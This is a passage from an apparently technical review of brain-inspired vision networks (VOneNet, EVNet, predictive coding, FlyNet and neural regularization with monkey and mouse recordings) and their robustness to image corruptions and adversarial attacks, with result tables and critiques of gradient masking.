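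Dapello and colleagues also changed the other parts of the front end one at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full VOneNet.

| Change to the front end | Under attack | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
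| No filters for coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Removing the fine-stripe filters helped most against noise and blur, which fits the idea that robust networks rely on coarse patterns. Three of the six changes improved performance on corruptions, so a more faithful model of V1 is not better in every respect.

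### Do the filters have to match V1?

Drawing the filters uniformly made little difference in 2020, but a later test found a larger effect. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) put the V1 model in front of the smaller ResNet-18 and trained the combined network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. One version drew its filters from the measured V1 distributions, and the other drew them uniformly from the same range. Neither version contained noise. The researchers trained each version four times and tested them only on corrupted images.

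Averaged over the 15 types of corruption, accuracy was 23.9% with the V1 distributions, 21.8% with the uniform ones and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The uniform version was only about two points less accurate than the V1 version (8.72% in relative terms), but the V1 version was ahead on every type of corruption. Filters shaped like those in V1 did not help unless their mix was also realistic.

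The word "necessary" in the title is still too strong, because the experiment compared V1's mix of filters with only one alternative, and that alternative includes some odd filters. In V1, stripe width and patch size are related, and some combinations hardly occur, but uniform sampling includes them all. The smallest permitted patches have a standard deviation of a tenth of a stripe cycle, or about 0.3 pixels for the finest stripes. A filter that small copies single pixels, along with any noise in them. Barbulescu and colleagues found that filters with fine stripes and small patches give the strongest responses, and that the uniform version has far more of them.

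They reject the explanation that the V1 version just blurs the image, because both versions have similar numbers of fine-stripe filters and the V1 version is slightly more accurate on clean images. But the result could still be due to the uniform mix being bad rather than V1's mix being especially good. One way to test this would be to use an artificial mix that leaves out the pixel-like filters but otherwise ignores the V1 data.

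### Adding the retina and thalamus

Signals reach V1 from the retina through the thalamus, and both do some processing that VOneNet leaves out. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a fixed model of these stages. It subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides by it, so that a scene looks similar in dim and bright light. It then applies filters that compare a small central area with its surroundings:

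$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right)-k\,\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

The radius of the center, *r_c*, is smaller than that of the surround, *r_s*, and *k* sets the relative strength of the surround. Three of the four filters compare colors, such as red in the center with green around it, and model the retina's midget cells. The fourth ignores color and models the larger parasol cells. Its output is also divided by the local contrast.

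On Tiny ImageNet, again without noise or attacks, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 22.0% accuracy on corrupted images. Adding only the V1 model raised this to 24.3%, adding only the retina and thalamus model raised it to 24.7%, and adding both raised it to 26.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. With VGG-16 as the trained part, the V1 model alone helped very little, but adding both models gave a relative gain of about 20%. Accuracy in fog and snow rose in the noise-free ResNet-18 versions, which is further evidence that noise causes VOneNet's trouble with fog.

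The 2025 version, called EVNet, uses the full ImageNet collection and has noise in both stages. Piper and colleagues also tested it on drawings, cartoons and other unusual renderings of the ImageNet classes.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Noise corruptions | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
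| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital corruptions | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renderings | 33.3% | 37.1% | 38.1% |

Each added stage improves most of these scores a little, but lowers clean accuracy and makes weather harder.

Piper and colleagues then removed parts of EVNet. The table shows some of the results, using only the six weakest attacks.

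| Network | Clean | Under attack | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVNet | 70.5% | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Without color (midget) pathway | 60.7% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Without parasol pathway | 70.3% | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| Without contrast normalization | 70.7% | 53.5% | 41.7% |
| Without retina and thalamus noise | 72.6% | 48.5% | 41.9% |
| Without the V1 model | 71.6% | 51.8% | 42.7% |

Removing the color pathway did the most damage, but mainly because it made the network worse at recognition in general. The network without it kept 77% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 76% for the full EVNet. Where the noise enters also matters, because removing the retina and thalamus noise cut that share to 67%, even though Piper and colleagues raised the V1 noise to compensate.

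Removing the V1 model, VOneNet's central component, from EVNet had little effect when the earlier stages remained. The network lost two points under attack and gained about a point on both clean and corrupted images. The parasol pathway and contrast normalization contributed most to EVNet's resemblance to V1 in how its units respond to stimuli of different sizes, yet removing either hardly affected robustness, so a front end can become more like V1 without making the network more robust. Dapello and colleagues had found the reverse in VOneNet, where noise made the network far more robust but barely changed how well it predicted V1 recordings.

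Training on distorted images improves accuracy on corrupted images much more than the front end does. PRIME, a method that applies random distortions to the training images, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from about 39% to 52.6%. Adding EVNet's front end raised this only to 53.2%, but it raised average accuracy over the twelve adversarial attacks from 14.3% to 30.7%, so the two methods complement each other.

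*Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Bansal and Kancharla, 2025) uses a model of the thalamus as a training penalty rather than as a front end. The penalty steers the network's gradients toward the structure of the image. Because it acts only during training, the trained network would have no noisy front end and would be easier to test. Mohammed (2025) builds V1's surround effects into standard networks to study their adversarial robustness. In these effects, activity around a neuron's own patch of the image strengthens or weakens its response. EVNet's ablations suggest that surround effects may add little, although its contrast normalization only roughly approximates them.

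### Retinal sampling and multiple fixations

The retina also samples the image unevenly. Its light-sensitive cones are densest where the eye is looking and sparser farther out, so we see a scene by looking at several points in turn. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, resampled images this way around five fixation points, ran the same network on each version, and averaged the five sets of class scores. A second design imitated the range of patch sizes that V1 neurons respond to. At each fixation it took four crops, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resized them all to 40 pixels, and gave each to a separate branch of the network.

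Both designs improved accuracy under PGD by up to about 30 percentage points for ε up to 0.02 (roughly 5/255), but the benefit disappeared at larger ε. Many of the tests used only ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, so this gain is not comparable with VOneNet's results on a thousand classes. On CIFAR-10, both designs had close to zero accuracy at ε = 0.05 and were less robust than adversarially trained networks.

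The retinal version didn't lose accuracy on clean images. On the full ImageNet it scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for a network that averaged five ordinary crops and 59.5% for a single ResNet-18. The version with four crop sizes scored only 56.3%.

In control experiments, averaging over five ordinary crops was less robust than retinal sampling, and shrinking and re-enlarging the image evenly made the network more fragile, so the uneven sampling itself seems to matter. Reddy and colleagues suggest that uneven sampling makes the network rely on larger features. For the design with four crop sizes, blurring the image gave part of the benefit, while splitting the network into branches that all used the same crop size gave none.

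Gradient masking is also less of a concern here than in VOneNet, because the five fixation points stay the same during testing and nothing is random. An attack with a very large limit reduced accuracy to zero, iterated attacks did at least as much damage as single-step ones, and attacks transferred from another network did much less damage. Most of the PGD attacks took only five steps, but the gains were about the same with 20. A real eye does not return to five fixed points, but a network that chose its fixations at random would require the attacker to average over them. Reddy and colleagues tried this in only one set of experiments, with five samples per gradient.

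## Networks with recurrent and top-down connections

VOneNet and EVNet change the first stage of a network, but the signal still passes through the layers only once. The visual cortex also has lateral connections between neurons within an area and top-down connections from later areas back to earlier ones. Researchers have added both kinds to artificial networks, which can then process the same image repeatedly and perhaps correct a first answer distorted by noise or an attack. Repetition also makes these networks harder to test, because a white-box attack has to compute gradients through every round of processing.

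### One sweep or several

A feedforward network computes each layer once. In a recurrent network, a layer's activity at one time step also affects the next step, through lateral connections to the same layer or top-down connections to earlier layers. Running a recurrent network for five steps is equivalent to running a feedforward network with five copies of its layers, all sharing the same weights. So if a recurrent network is more robust than a feedforward one, the reason may be the additional computation rather than the recurrent connections themselves.

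Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...*, looked for signs that the brain needs repeated processing. They reasoned that if it does, primates should outperform feedforward networks on some images, and the brain should take longer to process those images. They found such images, and the monkeys' IT cortex resolved them later than images the networks handled well.

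A delay is only indirect evidence, because a longer feedforward route could also cause one. Kar and James DiCarlo later used a drug to temporarily block part of the macaque prefrontal cortex during an object recognition task, as Neuroscience News reported in *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*. According to MIT News' article of the same name, the block affected the same images that feedforward models solved poorly and IT solved late. This makes top-down input a more convincing explanation for the delay.

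The monkey results are a good reason to expect recurrence to help with difficult images, but a weaker reason to expect it to help against attacks, because the images were not adversarial. In the human experiments described earlier, extra viewing time helped people recognize images despite perturbations made with ordinary networks, but it helped little when the perturbations were made with robust networks.

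### Predictive coding while the network looks

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, used predictive coding to process test images, not to train the classifier. They took two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and added feedback connections through which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. They froze the forward weights and trained the feedback weights to reconstruct the activity that clean images evoke. At test time, an image first passes through the network in the usual way. Each layer *n* then repeatedly updates its activity *e*:

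$$e_n(t+1)=\beta\,W^{f}e_{n-1}(t+1)+\lambda\,d_n(t)+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t)-\alpha\,\nabla E_{n-1}(t)$$

The first term is the input from the layer below, through the forward weights *W^f*. The second pulls the layer toward *d_n*, the layer above's prediction of its activity. The third keeps some of the layer's previous activity. In the last term, *E* is the mean squared difference between the activity of the layer below and this layer's prediction of it, so subtracting its gradient changes this layer's activity to predict the layer below better. The image and all the weights stay fixed.

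The default settings were *β* = 0.8, *λ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.01, which give feedback a small role because the forward signal has eight times the weight of the prediction from the layer above. Suppose the input from below would set a unit to 1, the layer above predicts 0.6, and neither changes. Ignoring the small *α* term, the unit settles at (0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6)/0.9, or about 0.96. The network can therefore revise its first answer only slightly unless many small changes add up across layers.

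The gains against random noise were accordingly modest. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after the first sweep and after 15 time steps.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | VGG16, first sweep | VGG16, 15 steps | EfficientNetB0, first sweep | EfficientNetB0, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
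| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

EfficientNetB0 gained almost seven points at the strongest noise but lost accuracy on clean images and at the mildest noise in the table. Choksi and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of corruption. With the default settings, the feedback reduced errors for several kinds of added noise but did not improve the average over all corruptions. The average improved after they tuned the settings on images with Gaussian noise. In later work with ResNets, the same group could always find settings that helped against one type of noise but had trouble finding a single set that worked for all types. This is a significant weakness, because a brain does not know in advance which corruption it will face.

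Choksi and colleagues attribute the gains to denoising, in which feedback moves noisy activity toward the activity a clean image would produce. Their measurements support this only in part. At the strongest noise in the table, VGG16's reconstruction came about 6% closer to the clean image over 15 steps. EfficientNetB0's came less than 1% closer, although its accuracy rose much more. Cleaner reconstruction therefore can't explain most of EfficientNetB0's gain.

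In the later layers of both networks, activity for noisy images became more similar to activity for the clean versions. Feedback could cause this by reducing the effect of the noise, or by making the activity for all images more alike. One could distinguish these explanations by measuring whether the activity for a noisy image moves closer to the activity for its own clean version than to the activity for other clean images.

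To test adversarial robustness, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 images that a network classified correctly at every time step and tried to alter each one so that the network would assign it to a particular wrong class. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later time steps, although the trend reversed for a few perturbation sizes. They also tried HopSkipJump on 100 images. This attack uses only the network's decisions, so gradient masking cannot explain a gain against it.

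Fooling the network at later steps took only a slightly larger perturbation, though. The tests also understate how fragile the networks are, because the attacks aimed for one particular class, which is harder than causing any error. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their models "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", and suggest adding adversarial training.

### Generative feedback under attack

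Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, trained the forward and feedback pathways together. Their network first produces a score for each class. A feedback pathway then works backward from those scores to generate the features that such an image should have. The network moves its own features *h* part of the way toward the generated features *g*, and classifies again:

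$$h \leftarrow h+\eta\,(g-h)$$

The network passes back all the class scores, not just the winning label, which keeps some of its uncertainty. If it passed back only the label, a wrong first guess could generate features of the wrong class and reinforce the mistake. The feedback also controls the forward pass directly, because some units reverse the sign of their input when the feedback signal is negative.

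On Fashion-MNIST, this feedback made a small network more robust without adversarial training, and training with more rounds of feedback helped further. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues combined the feedback with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different images.

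| Attack | No feedback | Feedback, last answer | Feedback, average of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD through all passes | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA through all passes | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |

The network with feedback scored more than six points higher than the one without it when each was judged by its worst result. On Fashion-MNIST, where both networks also had adversarial training, the gain by the same measure was only one to two and a half points.

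Even the six points are doubtful. PGD through all the passes should be at least as effective as PGD on the first pass alone, because it takes the whole computation into account, but it was less effective. In another version of the network, trained with one round of feedback, accuracy was 68.76% under PGD through all passes and 44.60% under PGD on the first pass alone. A study that used only PGD through all passes would have overestimated robustness by 24 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's switch-like units, which require an approximate gradient, and to the depth of the repeated computation, both of which are known causes of gradient masking.

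The SPSA results suggest the same thing. Without feedback, PGD lowered accuracy about 24 points more than SPSA did, but with feedback, PGD through all the passes lowered it only two to four points more. The gap most likely shrank because PGD was getting poor gradients from the feedback network. If so, a better attack could erase the six-point gain.

One such attack would raise the loss at all passes at once. Another simple check would count an image as robust only if it survives all the attacks, because the lowest average in the table can miss images that only one of the other attacks defeats. The evidence for the two-way network trained with equilibrium propagation is more convincing in this respect, because attacks on it grew stronger as they ran through more settling steps.

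### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Predictive coding can also work as a separate filter. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, placed a small predictive coding network in front of an ordinary classifier. The predictive coding network first settles while the attacked image stays fixed. The procedure then lets the pixels change to reduce the prediction errors and gives the altered image to the classifier.

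The filter worked well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error. On CIFAR-10 images that the predictive coding network had originally classified correctly, it cut a convolutional classifier's error rate on attacked images from 99.96% to 17.48%. It helped much less against FGSM, PGD and a similar iterated attack, where the average error rate fell only from 76.13% to 53.23%. Ganjidoost and Orchard leave explaining this difference to future work.

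A likely explanation is that Carlini–Wagner images lie just across the boundary between two classes, so many small changes would push them back. FGSM and PGD can use the full permitted perturbation to push an image further across. The predictive coding network classified only 22.59% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it had learned little about the objects. Yet even on images it had originally misclassified, it lowered the classifier's error rate under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 8%. The filter can evidently undo these attacks without recognizing the object, which fits this explanation. Gaussian blur also helped, but less on average, so the filter does something more useful than blurring.

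Ganjidoost and Orchard built every adversarial example against the classifier alone, without the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could run it normally on the forward pass, then compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Until someone tries this attack, the results show only that the filter protects against attackers who don't know about it.

### Does a larger feedforward network do as well?

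Choksi and colleagues compared their networks with the same networks after a single sweep, and Huang and colleagues used a baseline without the extra passes. In both cases the recurrent network did more computation than its baseline, so a larger feedforward network might have improved just as much.

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared the accuracy of 15 networks on difficult images. Nine of the networks were recurrent, with lateral connections, top-down connections or both, and ran for five time steps. The networks had to identify eight kinds of object, such as cats and buses, after the researchers had hidden parts of the objects, cluttered the background or scrambled the image.

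These images should have favored recurrence. A burst of patterned noise right after the image, which is thought to interrupt recurrent processing, lowered human participants' accuracy on the harder images but not significantly on the easier ones.

Among the networks, accuracy increased with the number of trainable weights, with a correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.75 on the harder images. Once Maniquet and colleagues accounted for size, recurrence had no significant effect. The two recurrent networks with both kinds of connection did about as well as feedforward versions enlarged to match them. The most accurate network, VGG16, is feedforward and very large.

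With only 15 networks, the study could have missed a small benefit from recurrence. But matching the networks by number of weights, if anything, favored the recurrent ones, because they use many of their weights at every time step and so do more computation per weight. The study did not include adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show whether recurrence helps against them.

Weak baselines can also make recurrence look better than it is. Choksi and colleagues reran the code for a predictive coding network that Wen and colleagues had reported in 2018 to be more accurate than its feedforward counterpart. Small changes to the training schedule raised the feedforward network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 60% to 70%, and adding normalization layers raised it to an average of 72%, matching the recurrent network. The recurrent network's total prediction error also grew over time steps, whereas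 predictive coding should reduce it.

A similar control for Predify would compare it with a feedforward network that has a conventional denoiser in front of it and uses the same amount of computation. If that network handled noise equally well, the feedback's resemblance to the brain would give it no special advantage over other ways of removing noise.

### A fly's wiring and a visual illusion

The networks described so far borrow a general principle from the brain. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested FlyNet, a network that uses the measured connections of the fruit fly's visual system. It has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections, but training on a motion task set only 734 free parameters. FlyNet's neurons change gradually over time and have some recurrent connections,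 but most of its wiring runs forward over short distances.

The researchers rendered videos of textured spheres and cubes flying toward the viewer and trained a small decoder to predict from the activity of FlyNet's motion-sensitive neurons whether each object would hit. They then attacked the system by changing the object's texture, so the pattern moved and grew with the object as it would in a real scene. FlyNet tolerated flicker and other common disturbances, but adversarial textures made the system fail to detect collisions.

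To find out why, they compared the attack with reverse-phi, an illusion that affects flies, monkeys and people. When a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames, it appears to move backward. The illusion depends on a simple comparison between neighboring points in the visual field:

$$g(\tau)=\left\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t)-C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\right\rangle$$

*C* is the brightness at a point relative to the average, *i* is the point nearer the center, *j* is its neighbor farther out, and the brackets mean an average over time and pairs of points. As an object approaches, its edges spread outward. If a bright edge (*C* = +1) passes *i* and reaches *j* after the delay *τ*, the first product is +1, which signals approach. If the contrast flips on the way, *C* at *j* is −1 and the first product is −1, which signals retreat even though the motion is the same.

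The adversarial textures also made *g* negative. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then designed textures to make *g* as low as possible, without using FlyNet. FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3 on these textures but stayed above 0.8 on textures that raised *g*. The researchers also modified an adversarial texture until FlyNet detected the collision again. The modified texture was just as unlike the training textures as the original, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure.

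The experiment shows that reversing this motion signal is enough to fool FlyNet, but not that every successful attack works this way. Comparisons of the neurons' overall activity are less persuasive. On a scale where the original texture scores 0 and reverse-phi scores 1, the adversarial texture scored 0.20, but the modified texture that no longer fooled FlyNet still scored 0.15. The next step would be to show the textures to real flies. If the flies failed to escape, that would be direct evidence that a brain shares a weakness found by attacking a model of it.

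The study also compared FlyNet with other networks. CTRNN has similar dynamics and connects the same types of neurons, but doesn't follow the measured connections between individual cells. A sparse version has as many connections as FlyNet. The feedforward network in the table takes two frames at a time as input, and RAFT is a much larger motion-detection network that can refine its estimate repeatedly. The robustness scores are average accuracies over a range of PGD attack strengths, so 1 would mean no errors. One column covers attacks with a limit on the overall length of the change to the texture, and the other covers attacks with a limit on the largest change at any point.

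| Network | Compute (billions of operations) | Robustness, length limit | Robustness, per-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.186 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Sparse CTRNN | 0.183 | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| CTRNN | 0.783 | 0.537 | 0.658 |
| Feedforward, two frames | 78.8 | 0.385 | 0.592 |
| RAFT, 1 round | 9,029 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| RAFT, 6 rounds | 17,380 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| RAFT, 12 rounds | 27,402 | 0.766 | 0.793 |

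The fly's wiring did not make the network more robust to attack. FlyNet did about as well as the feedforward network and worse than both versions of CTRNN. *FlyHack*, the fly-model study described earlier, found an advantage over a conventional network, but it used a different task and attacked a different part of the input.

FlyNet's clearest advantage is its efficiency. It withstood ordinary video disturbances nearly as well as CTRNN while using about a quarter of the computation. But the sparse CTRNN used just as little, so the saving seems to come from having few connections rather than from the fly's particular pattern of them. Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained or used only one network of each design, and the sparse CTRNN has over two thousand times as many free parameters as FlyNet, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wiring.

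The apparent protection from repeated processing is clearest in RAFT, whose scores rise with each increase in the number of rounds, but only under white-box attacks. Extra rounds made no difference to attacks that estimated the gradient from outputs or transferred textures from another network, as one would expect if the repetition mainly obscured the gradient. Another sign of an obscured gradient is that the Carlini–Wagner attack never made the 12-round version misclassify 80% of frames, even though the attack has no fixed size limit. When the researchers retrained RAFT on the same low-resolution input as FlyNet, extra rounds had little or no consistent effect even under white-box attack.

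The feedforward network became more robust to all six kinds of ordinary disturbance the study tested, including flicker, fog and random noise, when it received five or ten frames at once instead of two. The extra frames were enough to produce this gain without any recurrent connections.

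## Networks trained to match brain recordings

In neural regularization, researchers record how neurons respond to a set of images, then add a training penalty that pushes a network's internal activity toward the recordings. Unlike VOneNet and FlyNet, this method doesn't rely on what neuroscientists already know about a visual system's filters or wiring. If some property of brain activity makes vision robust, the network might acquire it even though nobody has identified it yet.

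These networks are also easier to test than most brain-inspired designs. Researchers need the recordings only during training, and the finished network is usually an ordinary feedforward classifier without added noise or spiking neurons. An attacker can compute its gradient in the normal way, so gradient masking is less of a concern.

### The similarity penalty

A network's units don't correspond one to one with neurons, so many of these studies compare patterns of similarity between images. Li, Brendel and colleagues set out a version of this method in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). For each pair of images *i* and *j*, they computed

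$$S_{ij}=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\lVert r_i-\bar r\rVert\,\lVert r_j-\bar r\rVert}$$

where *r* is the list of neural responses to an image and *r̄* is the average list over all images. *S* is 1 when two images move the neurons away from their average in the same direction, and −1 when they move them in opposite directions. The same formula gives the similarity of two images inside the network. Training then minimizes

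$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}\right)-\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\right)\right]^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and *α* sets the weight given to the brain data. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the loss penalizes errors about very similar images more heavily. If the brain's similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the penalty is 0.24. If they are 0.97 and 0.90, the penalty is 0.38, although the gap is much smaller.

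At each training step, the network classifies a batch of labeled pictures and then processes pairs of the images the animals saw. The labeled pictures can differ from the images the animals saw, so researchers can reuse old recordings for a new task.

The penalty does not involve attacked images, since the animals in these experiments saw only ordinary photographs. It controls how far apart the network places different photographs, not how quickly its activity changes when someone alters a few pixels. Li and colleagues reason that an adversarial example looks the same as the original to a viewer, so the two probably evoke similar brain activity, and a network with brain-like features should treat them alike too. But Prince and colleagues' monkey experiments showed that ordinary and adversarially trained networks can match neurons' responses to photographs about equally well, so a close match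 is compatible with very different degrees of robustness.

### Why the recordings need denoising

VOneNet uses noise to imitate the variability of neural responses, but this variability is a problem when recordings serve as a training target. Animals add to it by moving their eyes or running. Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grayscale photographs. To include as many different images as possible, they repeated only 100 of them, ten times each, and so had a single noisy response per neuron to each of the other 5,000.

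They dealt with this by training a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image and the mouse's pupil size, eye position and running speed. They then replaced the recordings with the predictions, giving more weight to neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well. On the repeated images, similarities computed from single responses had a correlation of 0.39 with those computed from averaged responses, compared with 0.73 for similarities computed from the model's predictions.

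Denoising was essential, because a classifier trained on similarities from the raw recordings did not gain the same robustness. The drawback is that the denoised similarities come from an artificial network fitted to the recordings, so the classifier may also acquire some of that network's properties.

### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the V1 of awake mice, and averaged the similarities between responses to different images over eight sessions. They then trained ResNet-18 on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, with a penalty based on these similarities. The penalty could act on any of five layers, and training usually settled on a fairly early one.

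Under the strongest random noise tested, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

The adversarial tests were unusually thorough. For each of 1,000 images, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would cause an error. They used PGD with up to 200 steps and an attack that follows the boundary between classes, and they tuned the attack settings for each network. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the median change needed per pixel rose from 0.0025 without the mouse data to 0.0034 with it (about 0.64/255 to 0.87/255). The median overall length of the change rose from 0.09 to 0.13. An attacker who could change each pixel by one brightness step (1/255) would still fool the network trained with mouse data on more than half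 of the images.

The improvement is probably real, because Li and colleagues later ran several more attacks and again found that, on most measures, fooling the regularized network took larger changes to the images. Shuffled brain data also helped, though less, so not all of the gain came from what the mice's neurons encoded.

### Monkey V1

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues used recordings from 392 neurons in three anesthetized macaques. Their network, CORnet-Z, is a small classifier whose four blocks stand for the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. They applied a similarity penalty to the V1 block during only the first 10 of 100 passes through the CIFAR-100 training images.

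The network ended up slightly more accurate, and the share of its errors that fell within the right broad group, such as calling a mouse a hamster, rose from 22.8% to 23.9%. It also learned better when the researchers gave between 10% and 50% of the training images wrong labels. This robustness is useful, but it applies to mistakes in the training data rather than to changes in the images the network later classifies. Applying the same kind of penalty to deeper layers with recordings from V4 or IT lowered accuracy, though Federer and colleagues suggest that they may not have found the right settings.

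Safarani, Nix and colleagues ran the best test of whether training on monkey V1 data helps networks classify distorted images, in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021). They recorded 458 neurons in two awake macaques while the animals viewed about 24,000 photographs. They then trained a VGG-19 network to classify images and, from an early layer, to predict the neurons' responses. Li and colleagues argue that predicting responses constrains a network less than matching similarities does, because the extra stage that turns network activity into predicted responses can compensate for differences between the network and the brain.

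Safarani and colleagues let training set the balance between the two tasks:

$$L=\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n$$

Both *σ* values are adjustable. Raising one reduces the weight of its task, while the logarithm keeps *σ* from growing without limit. For fixed losses, the best weight for each task is 1 divided by twice its loss, so both tasks contribute equally to the total however large their errors are.

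The team tested the network on 14 distortions of Tiny ImageNet that it had not seen in training. For each distortion, they divided the network's accuracy by that of the same network trained only to classify. The average ratio was 118%. This score gives a lot of weight to distortions on which the ordinary network does badly. A five-point gain counts as 150% if the ordinary network's accuracy is 10%, but as 112.5% if it is 40%. Accuracy on undistorted images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

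Accuracy rose on nine of the 14 distortions, mostly kinds of noise, blur and digital damage such as compression. It did not improve on weather effects as a group. VOneNet also did poorly on weather, but largely because of its simulated noise, which this network lacks.

They also used a predictive model to denoise the responses. Training on the real responses instead raised the score to only 109%. Denoising may not fully explain the difference, because the model could supply responses for all 100,000 training images, while the real recordings covered about 24,000 other photographs.

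Safarani and colleagues examined what the network had learned by reconstructing noisy images from the activity of the layer they had trained on V1 data. They limited the total contrast of each reconstruction, which forced it to keep whatever affected the layer most. Reconstructions from the ordinary network kept much of the noise, while those from the network trained on monkey data put more of the contrast into edges and the parts of a picture that people tend to look at. Filtering out fine detail did not reproduce this effect. The researchers stress that the link between these regions and robustness is only a correlation, and they did not run adversarial attacks.

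Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues did run one, in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022). They again used CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 and the recordings from anesthetized monkeys, but replaced the similarity penalty with deep canonical correlation analysis. One small network compresses the classifier's V1 activity into ten numbers, and another does the same for the neural responses. Training maximizes the correlation between the two sets of numbers. This lets the method ignore unreliable neurons and capture nonlinear relationships, but it leaves most of the classifier's activity free to differ from the brain's.

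Accuracy on clean images rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, while Pirlot and colleagues report 49.5% for Federer and colleagues' method. The network was also more accurate under weak and moderate FGSM attacks, but this advantage disappeared as the attacks grew stronger. This is weak evidence of robustness, because some of the advantage must come from the network's five-point lead on clean images and because FGSM takes only one step.

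The accuracy gain nearly disappeared on ResNet-50, a better network, where the best setting raised clean accuracy from 68.14% to 68.61%. Pirlot and colleagues suggest that this network may already form detailed, brain-like representations without being trained to match brain recordings.

### Monkey IT, and several areas at once

The activity of V1 neurons changes when the eyes move slightly. IT neurons are less sensitive to position, which makes them a more natural target for a network that has to recognize objects.

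Several of VOneNet's developers took this approach in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022). They started with CORnet-S, a deeper relative of CORnet-Z already trained to classify ImageNet images, and trained its later stages to match recordings from macaque IT. The match also improved for monkeys and images left out of training, so the network had not just memorized the recordings. As the match improved, the network became more robust to white-box attacks and its errors became more like people's.

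The change in the network's errors is interesting because robustness alone doesn't guarantee it. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which robust networks still made different errors from people. Matching IT thus seems to make a network's errors more like people's, which other ways of making it robust often don't do.

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell then tested whether matching V1, V4 and IT together works better still, in *Monkey upload* (2026). They used CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy on 19 kinds of corruption, with ten training runs per method. They compared three penalties:

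- Deep canonical correlation analysis, the method Pirlot and colleagues had used.
- InfoNCE, which trains the network to pick out the brain response that belongs to an image from the responses to other images.
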